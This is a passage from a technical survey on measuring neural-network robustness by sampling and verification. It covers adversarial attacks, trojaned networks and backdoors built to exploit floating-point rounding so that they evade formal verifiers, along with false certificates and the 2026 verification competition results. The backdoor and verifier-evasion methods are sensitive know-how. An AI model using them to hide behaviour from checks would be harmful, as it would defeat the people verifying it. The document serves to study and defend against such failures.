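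Part of the link between noise and distance follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a share $p$ (below one half) of the noisy copies are errors, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ of an error. For a given $p$, no boundary shape gives a larger median distance than a flat one. The theorem doesn't cover the distance from the clean image to the nearest error, which Ford and colleagues could only measure.

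Defended networks fit the formula less well. On CIFAR-10, the nearest errors of a network trained on adversarial examples were further away than predicted. On MNIST, adversarial training improved robustness to small perturbations but not to noise. Consistent with this, PROVERO's adversarial hardness correlated less strongly with attack distances on some defended networks.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, repeated the comparison with pre-trained ImageNet networks. On ResNet50, a gradient attack succeeded on 94.2% of the images. For each of those images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as long as the smallest successful attack. Only 2.5% of the images changed class under any of these perturbations. On VGG19, the attack succeeded on 97.1% of the images, and at least one random perturbation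 changed the class of 1.4% of those.

They also prove a bound for uniform samples from a ball of radius $\delta$ when a flat boundary lies at distance $\epsilon$:

$$p \le \frac12\left(1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

For ImageNet and $\delta = 10\epsilon$, this is about $10^{-329}$. Although such a perturbation is ten times as long as the attack, its component toward the boundary is typically only about 1/39 of the attack's length.

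The measured rates are far above the bound, however. On CIFAR-10, about 41% of the attackable images changed class under random perturbations ten times as long as the attack's. If the boundaries were flat and at the measured distances, 2,000 samples would change the class of at most 0.02% of these images. Either the attack missed closer errors or the boundaries curve towards the images. The flat model explains why random perturbations are much less effective than attacks, but it does not predict how often they succeed.

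Sutton and colleagues conclude that the number of samples needed to find adversarial weaknesses with random noise grows exponentially with the input dimension. This holds when the total length of the noise stays fixed as the dimension grows. If the noise per colour value stays fixed instead, as in Ford and colleagues' experiments, the formula for the number of samples no longer includes the dimension.

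Sampling can also show that an attack result is misleading. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had seemed to work only because they made the gradients useless to attackers. None of them reduced the error rate in Gaussian noise, which can be measured without gradients, so a quick noise test would have raised doubts about all of them.

### Uniform samples lie near the surface

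The volume of a ball in $d$ dimensions grows with the $d$-th power of its radius. In a ball of radius $r$, the share of points further than $\rho$ from the centre is therefore

$$1 - \left(\frac{\rho}{r}\right)^{d}.$$

When points are sampled uniformly from a high-dimensional ball, most of them lie near its surface. Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2007) call this the surface effect in *A Statistical Theory for the Analysis of Uncertain Systems*. In 50 dimensions, 99.5% of the points lie in the outer tenth of the radius. For an ImageNet input, all but about three in ten million lie in the outer 0.01% of it.

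In practice, a density "within radius $r$" is therefore a density at radius $r$. Imagine a classifier of 784-pixel images that errs on every perturbation whose length is between 10% and 90% of the radius, and on no others. Its adversarial density in the ball is about $10^{-36}$, so sampling would almost certainly miss the errors. That density is correct for the uniform distribution, but it is of no use to someone whose perturbations are usually about half the radius in length.

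Chen and colleagues, who work on control systems, had the opposite concern. In their field, small disturbances are more likely than large ones and do less harm, so uniform sampling makes a system look worse than it is. They instead draw the direction at random and the length uniformly between 0 and $r$, which gives every layer of the ball the same weight. The imaginary classifier would then have an error rate of 80%.

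Let $Q(\rho)$ be the share of good outcomes when the perturbation's length is uniform between 0 and $\rho$. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest value of $Q(\rho)$ for any $\rho$ up to $r$ is a lower limit on the share of good outcomes under any distribution that meets two conditions. The distribution must treat all directions alike, and longer perturbations must be no more likely than shorter ones. Independent noise on every pixel does not meet the second condition, because its length is nearly always close to $\sigma\sqrt n$.

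### How the distribution can reverse a ranking

The choice between a box (an $L_\infty$ ball) and a round ball (an $L_2$ ball) can decide which of two networks looks more robust. For images with 784 pixels, typical points of a box that lets each pixel change by up to 0.1 are as far from the original image as typical points of a round ball of radius 1.62.

Suppose network A changes its output when one particular pixel brightens by more than 0.1. No point in the box brightens a pixel that much, so A's density there is zero. In the ball, a single pixel's change is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.058, so it exceeds 0.1 at about 4% of points. Network B changes its output when the average brightness of the whole image rises by more than 0.0042, which happens at about 2% of points in either set. A is therefore better than B under box sampling but worse under ball sampling.

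B gives the same result both times because it adds up many small independent changes, and such sums are approximately normally distributed whatever the distribution of each change. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) uses this fact to extend formulas for Gaussian noise to other kinds of independent noise. The argument fails for A, whose output depends on one pixel.

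Which of two real models is steadier can also depend on the perturbation. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) compares DINO v2 and CLIP, two general-purpose image models, using a score where lower means steadier. Under JPEG compression DINO v2 scores 0.038 and CLIP 0.084, but under defocus blur DINO v2 scores 0.146 and CLIP 0.108. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 helped against noise and blur but cut accuracy under the most severe contrast change from about 85% to 55%. A rate measured with pixel noise is therefore weak evidence of how often a model's output would change under fog or poor lighting.

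### A cautious rate when the distribution is unknown

Often nobody knows the distribution of the perturbations a network will meet. Wang and colleagues, who first proposed their method in November 2025, suggest reporting the result for the least favourable distribution in a permitted family $P$:

$$\inf_{\omega \in P}\ \Pr_{\varepsilon \sim \omega}\bigl[\text{the class of } x+\varepsilon \text{ is correct}\bigr].$$

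If $P$ contains every distribution, including those that always produce one chosen perturbation, this is the worst case. A smaller family gives a value between the worst case and the rate under ordinary noise.

Their program uses mixtures of Gaussians. A small network sets the mixture's weights, means and variances, and can use features of the image or its label. Training adjusts this network so that the perturbations reduce the classifier's margin for the correct class, and a final step keeps every perturbation inside the $L_\infty$ ball. The program then samples from the learned mixture on test images. The table shows the share of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images that keep their class at radius 16/255.

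| Network | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned distribution | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 97.2% | 95.3% | 76.3% | 0% |
| WideResNet50 | 96.3% | 94.2% | 81.3% | 0% |
| ResNet50 | 94.9% | 92.4% | 86.8% | 0% |
| VGG16 | 93.4% | 89.1% | 74.5% | 0% |

ResNet18 ranks first under both kinds of ordinary noise but third under the learned distribution, while ResNet50 moves from third to first. Much of this reversal seems to come from the search rather than the networks. By default, the program uses image features from the network under test. Switching to ResNet18's features lowered ResNet50's share from 86.8% to 80.1%, and switching to ResNet50's features raised ResNet18's share from 76.3% to 86.4%.

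Wang and colleagues call their estimates conservative, which is true compared with estimates from ordinary noise. But each learned mixture is only one member of the family, so the true minimum can be much lower. A mixture that can use the image can also ignore it, so its minimum can't be higher than that of a mixture that can't use the image. Yet on ResNet18, with seven components, the search reached 84.2% when the mixture could use the image and 73.3% when it could not. The lowest figure, 64.9%, came from a mixture that used only the label.

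The learned distribution is also unrelated to any real source of noise, because it is learned from images and the classifier's responses to them. If engineers can record the actual sensor's noise, they can sample from those recordings to measure more directly how often the output changes.

### Failures that need a particular pattern

A trojaned network, like those in the NPAQ experiments, can behave normally on all inputs except those with the attacker's pattern. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists such backdoors among the attacks on training data.

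Random perturbations almost never contain the pattern that changes the output. If the pattern requires 16 pixels to lie in the top tenth of their permitted ranges, a uniform sample from the box contains it with probability $10^{-16}$. By the zero-change rule, showing that the failure rate is no higher than that would take about $3 \times 10^{16}$ samples with no output change. Splitting helps only if the score rises as more of the pattern appears.

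Exact methods can also miss a backdoor. If the pattern that triggers it is a white square on a dark background and each pixel may change by at most 0.1, no input in the perturbation set contains the pattern. A verifier would correctly prove that the output never changes within that set, even though the network still has the backdoor.

An analyst who knows the pattern that triggers a backdoor can easily measure the failures by sampling from images that contain it. Otherwise, neither a low sampled failure rate nor a proof for small perturbations is evidence that a network has no backdoor.

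### A few fragile images behind a good average

Papers usually report one rate averaged over many test images. Suppose we test two networks on 1,000 images each, and both have an average violation rate of 0.1%. In the first network, ten images have a rate of 10% and the other 990 have zero. In the second, every image has a rate of 0.1%.

With one random perturbation per image, each network produces about one changed output, so the results look alike. With 100 perturbations per image, all the changes in the first network come from the same ten images, about ten changes each. In the second network, the output changes at least once for about 95 images, and nearly always just once. A user who depends on one of the ten fragile images in the first network gets a wrong answer one time in ten, even though the average is 0.1%.

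Screening for such images takes little compute. Thirty perturbations per image would flag an image with a 10% rate about 96% of the time, and the analyst could then test the flagged images with fresh samples.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 models, includes a ResNet-18 with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 that keeps its predicted class under an average of 97.6% of uniform perturbations with radius 0.03. But only 89.8% of the images keep their class under at least 99% of the perturbations. For the overall average to be 2.4% changed, the other tenth of the images must change class under an average of between 14% and 23% of perturbations.

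Sampling each image thoroughly takes more computation, so Han and colleagues estimate each image's rate from the network's gradients. They treat the boundary with each rival class as flat and calculate how often Gaussian noise crosses at least one boundary. Their formula uses a joint normal distribution with one dimension per rival class, which accounts for the angles between the boundaries and avoids double-counting noise that crosses more than one. The formula is exact for linear models, and its error grows with the noise level and the curvature of the boundaries. Using it, they found that ordinary networks are much more robust on some classes than on others.

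Averages also hide the worst cases when an attacker chooses the perturbations. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes that a figure such as "90% robust accuracy" gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack, and proposes audits that deliberately search for them.

### When the sampled rate is the right quantity

If nobody is choosing the perturbations, one harmful perturbation among trillions hardly matters. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises objects in front of a self-driving car. Perfect robustness is almost certainly out of reach, so the manufacturer needs to know whether the probability of failure is acceptable. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* likewise argues that worst-case tests are often unnecessary for large models in benign environments.

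The acceptable rate of changed outputs depends on how many inputs the network will process. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a changed output, a change occurs about every nine hours. The rate also determines how likely an attacker is to succeed by guessing. At an adversarial density of 0.001, an attacker who tries 1,000 random perturbations of one image has a 63% chance of finding at least one that changes the output.

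Worst-case robustness can also be so strict that no classifier could achieve it. Suppose two images of different classes, with 784 pixels each, lie a distance $r$ apart. Their balls of radius $r$ overlap, so no classifier can give the right answer throughout both. But if the boundary is a flat plane halfway between them, Sutton and colleagues' bound shows that it cuts off less than $10^{-49}$ of each ball, so a classifier can easily be correct on all but a trillionth of the perturbations. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) describes the general effect, in which forcing each prediction to agree with all its neighbours adds errors that no training can remove.

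Training against the worst case is also overly conservative in practice, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which recommends training for robustness to most perturbations instead. The table shows *PRBench* results for both approaches, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The two noise columns count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, and the AutoAttack column counts all test images.

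| Training data | Accuracy without noise | Unchanged, noise radius 0.03 | Unchanged, noise radius 0.12 | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary images | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% |
| images with uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | about 0% |
| PGD attacks | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |
| attacks from large error regions | 86.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 44.0% |

Training on noise improves the sampled rate but gives almost no protection against attacks, while training on attacks improves both. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods that target the sampled rate.

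The lower accuracy of the attack-trained networks weakens this argument. Multiplying a network's accuracy by the share of outputs that noise leaves unchanged shows how often it gives the right answer under noise, leaving out cases where noise corrects a mistake. At radius 0.03, the network trained on PGD attacks is right less often than the one trained on noise (84% versus 93%), despite its better robustness score. At radius 0.12, it is right more often (80% versus 66%).

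In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) seek a compromise by training on adversarial examples but giving less weight to the most harmful ones. They report consistent improvements in the sampled rate. Their method uses a lower bound on the share of unchanged outputs, which simplifies to Markov's inequality: the violation rate is at most the average loss on noisy inputs divided by the smallest loss an error can have. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss on an error is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so an average loss of 0.01 under noise means that at most 1.4% of the noisy inputs change the output. The bound is loose, but it explains why lowering the average loss on noisy images also lowers the violation rate. The bound does not limit how close the nearest error may be.

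## When a proven answer is wrong

A verifier proves a statement about a mathematical function, but the deployed network is a program that rounds after nearly every operation. The verifier is also a program and can have bugs. Sometimes the analyst has proved something only about a simplified version of the network or its inputs. A proof that no input changes the output is wrong if it overlooks a single input that does, whereas the error in a violation rate depends on how many inputs are affected.

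### Rounding and the order of operations

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. In single precision, $2^{24} + 1$ rounds back to $2^{24}$, so $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0. Double precision gives the correct answer, 1, and so does single precision if the subtraction comes first. A neural network adds up long lists of numbers, and the order of the additions can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the program processes at once.

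Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate proofs about ordinary trained networks. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, and darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They then searched for a permitted perturbation that the running program classified differently. They tested 64 images with five ways of computing the same network and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest but least accurate way accounted for 32 of them.

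The incomplete verifier CROWN could not prove any of the darkened MNIST images robust, so it produced no false proofs for them. Because its bounds are loose, they can remain valid despite small rounding errors.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much protection such slack gives. The certifier uses an upper limit on how fast the network's scores can change as the input moves. It was formally verified and calculated with exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. Murray found false certificates for all three networks tested, but only at radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. When the networks ran in 16-bit precision, the radii were thousands of times larger, up to about 0.009. At the standard radii of 0.14 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no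 false certificates.

Certificates are most likely to fail at the edge of the certified radius. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched there and found violations of over 50% of the certificates for random linear classifiers, up to 23% for a linear classifier trained on MNIST and up to 15% for a neural network. Linear classifiers are the easiest to attack because a formula gives their exact distance to the decision boundary, so the certified radius has no safety margin. Rounding in the measured length of the perturbation also raised these rates. Under a stricter rule that excludes this effect, the rates were lower but still above zero.

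### Networks designed to exploit rounding

An attacker who chooses the weights can do much more. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network with hidden behaviour that MIPVerify failed to detect because of numerical errors in its solver. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, instead exploited the difference between the mathematical network and the deployed one. They added a few units whose rounded sum depends on the precision or the order of the additions, and used that sum to switch on a backdoor.

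One of these networks classified 98.11% of MNIST test images correctly in 64-bit precision and 0.11% in 32-bit precision. Another had an accuracy of 0.11% when a graphics card processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten together. Szász and colleagues tried four such attacks on ten verifier configurations, and every configuration missed at least two. (None of their test environments triggered the hardest of the four, so that backdoor was possible but not observed.)

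Such a backdoor can raise the share of wrong answers around an image from almost zero to almost 100%. But the adversarial density might hardly change, because the original image also changes class.

Murray made a subtler change to the weights, adding large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors behind. The altered MNIST network lost only 0.07 percentage points of accuracy, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. A search found counterexamples for 24 of them (0.25%) at the standard radius. For similar networks on two other datasets, the search refuted 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates.

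### False certificates from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns a sampled rate into a certified radius, and floating-point arithmetic can make that radius wrong. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, demonstrate this with a classifier that takes a single number as input. It subtracts 210/255 from the input, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result equals the input. In exact arithmetic, it always returns 1.

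In floating point, the base classifier returned 1 for practically all noisy copies of 210/255, which gave a certified radius of 1.26. The input 0 is within that radius, at a distance of 0.82, but the base classifier returned 1 for just 46% of its noisy copies, so the smoothed classifier returns 0 there. Rounding raised the share of these copies classified as 0 from none to 54%.

Both sampled rates are accurate for the program that ran. The theorem fails because it assumes the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap. In floating point, adding noise to 210/255 produces only some of the numbers that adding noise to 0 can produce, so a noisy value contains some information about the original value. With thousands of pixel values, the two sets of noisy images barely overlap.

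Voráček and Hein used this to build a classifier with a certified radius of 3 on all 1,000 CIFAR-10 images they considered, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Their corrected procedure takes almost no extra computation for 8-bit images. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, it gave nearly the same certificates as the standard procedure, so the problem seems to matter mainly when someone has designed the network to exploit it.

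### How far rounding can move a rate

A simple bound shows why rounding usually matters less for rates than for yes/no answers. Let $s(x)$ be the exact score, with a changed output when $s(x) > 0$, and suppose that rounding alters the score by at most $\eta$. Only inputs with a score within $\eta$ of zero can be affected, so

$$|p_{\text{deployed}} - p_{\text{exact}}| \le \Pr\bigl[\,|s(X)| \le \eta\,\bigr].$$

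On the unit square with the threshold at 1.8, an error of $\eta = 10^{-6}$ can change the rate of 0.02 by only about $2 \times 10^{-7}$. If the threshold is 2, no input changes the output in exact arithmetic. Rounding could still change the output in a corner triangle of area $5 \times 10^{-13}$, which would make the yes/no answer wrong but shift the rate by only that area.

Rounding is therefore negligible for an ordinary network with a violation rate of 1%. It matters for a relative guarantee on a rate near $10^{-12}$, and for a network designed to make $\eta$ as large as the scores.

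Murray's remedy for yes/no certificates is to calculate a value of $\eta$ that holds throughout the ball and require the correct class's margin to be larger by that amount. The stricter test eliminated few certificates on most of the networks tested, but more on CIFAR-10. A branch-and-bound tool could require the same extra margin before counting a region as decided.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

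Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition where each tool must either prove a property or give a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, and the organisers recorded 1,135 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples.

| Tool | Correct answers | Incorrect, or counterexample missing |
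|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| the other seven tools | 11,160 | 27 |

Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples, so most of the 1,135 errors are probably not false proofs. Vibecheck came second with no recorded errors, even though its developers wrote it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code.

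The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime. The input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses the specification by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't use that counterexample to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

The competition can therefore detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. The competition results can't show whether ACT was better on this benchmark or wrong.

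SobolBox, a tool based on sampling and optimisation, is another example. Its author calls its safety claims unsound because they mean only that the search found no violation. It still received credit for 204 such claims and full marks on two benchmarks, though it had two recorded errors on other benchmarks.

A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but a negative total on one benchmark counts as zero in the final ranking. NeuralSAT had 86 incorrect answers on a benchmark of sentence classifiers and still finished fourth overall.

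Two benchmarks are designed to reveal errors. One encodes logic formulas with known answers as networks, and the other includes counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN's only recorded error was on the second. The organisers plan to explore using known answers as the ground truth. In the longer term, they aim to require proofs that a separate program can check.

Checkable proofs would catch many software bugs, as they did in Yang and colleagues' counter for binarized networks, but they would not fix the rounding problem, since the certifier that Murray refuted was formally verified.

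A software bug can make a computed rate wrong by any amount. If a verifier wrongly declares the top right quarter of the unit square safe, the proven upper bound falls to zero although the true rate is 2%. If the square is divided into cells of side 0.01, one wrong verdict changes a bound by only 0.0001, but the same bug may affect many cells. A sound but incomplete verifier causes a milder problem. Marzari and colleagues note that using one in their exact counter can make the count too high.

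### Counting a different set or a different network

An exact count on a grid can be far from the rate on the continuous set when violations are rare. With the threshold at 1.98, the true rate on the unit square is 0.02%. On a grid with spacing 0.1, only the corner point violates the property, so the count gives 1 in 121, or 0.83%, about 40 times too high. A spacing of 0.01 gives 0.029%, still almost 50% too high.

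A grid can also miss every violation. If the output changes only in a square of side 0.05 centred at (0.65, 0.55), the true rate is 0.25%, but the coarser grid has no point inside the square, so it counts no violations.

Sometimes the real inputs lie on a grid, and the continuous set only approximates them. An 8-bit camera image, for example, has only 256 brightness levels per colour value. The perturbations in PROVERO's ImageNet tests were typically far smaller than one level. Saving an image with such a small perturbation as an ordinary 8-bit file would round it back to the original, so a system that reads these files would have a violation rate of zero.

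Replacing a network with a binarized version is riskier. Marzari and colleagues point out that binarization generally does not preserve the violating inputs. Suppose a unit turns on when $0.9b_1 + 0.1b_2 + 0.1b_3$ exceeds 0.5, where each $b_i$ is 0 or 1. It is on for four of the eight possible inputs. If we replace every weight with 1 and keep the threshold, it is on for seven. Raising the threshold to 1.5 brings the count back to four, but two of the eight inputs still give a different result from the original unit.

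There is no general limit on how much binarization can change the rate, so a count from NPAQ is useful only if the binarized network is the one that will run. In that case, binarization is an advantage because the sums inside the network are whole numbers, which computers add without rounding. Jia and Rinard recommend heavily quantized networks for this reason.

### Sampling the program that will run

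Running the deployed program on random inputs avoids these modelling gaps, because each run includes the rounding, the library's order of operations and any bugs. The statistical limits remain, so a set of runs with no changed outputs gives only an upper limit on the rate.

The sampling tests also have to run in the same environment as the deployed system. The backdoor of Szász and colleagues appears when the graphics card processes one image at a time, so testing images in batches of ten would have missed it. If the deployed system uses several kinds of hardware, the analyst should test each one.

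The program must also behave the same way on every call. Voráček and Hein give the example of a classifier that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 from then on. A sample of the first 100,000 calls would contain only 0s and miss the later behaviour. Restarting the program between samples would not help if the program stores its call count on disk, so an analyst who distrusts the supplier also needs to inspect the code.

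### Checking a proven bound with samples

Random samples can also test a verifier's result. Suppose a verifier reports a proof that the violation rate is at most 1%, but 30 of 1,000 random inputs violate the property. If the rate were at most 1%, fewer than one in a million samples of that size would contain 30 or more violations. Either the proof is wrong or the sample came from a different input distribution.

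If the tool reports that there are no violations, a single violation found by sampling refutes that result without any statistics. But a sample with no violations is only weak evidence that the proof is correct, because sampling can easily miss rare violations.

Exact counts can be checked more closely against sampling. For one ACAS Xu network, the counter ProVe_SLR gave a rate of 2.2%, while a million samples gave 2.26% with a standard error of about 0.015 percentage points. The published exact rate has too few digits to show whether the two results agree. An unrounded rate of 2.24% would be consistent with the samples, but 2.20% would differ from them by four standard errors, and one of the results would probably be wrong.

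The check is more likely to catch an error when the analyst samples inside each region the verifier has decided. Suppose the verifier wrongly labels a box safe, the box holds a ten-thousandth of the input space, and 1% of its points are violations. Random sampling finds one of these violations once in a hundred tries on average if it is confined to the box, compared with once in a million if it covers the whole space.

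Sampling can also test the intermediate steps of a proof. Ladner and colleagues describe how ACT compares sampled runs of the network with the bounds it has computed. If a hidden unit takes a value outside its proven range, the bounds are wrong for the program that ran, even if the output never changes. ACT still had ten recorded errors in the competition, so such checks probably don't catch everything.

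When a sample contradicts a proof, running the same input in exact arithmetic helps find the cause. If the violation remains, the error is in the verifier or its specification. If it disappears, the cause is rounding or some other difference between the deployed program and the mathematical network.
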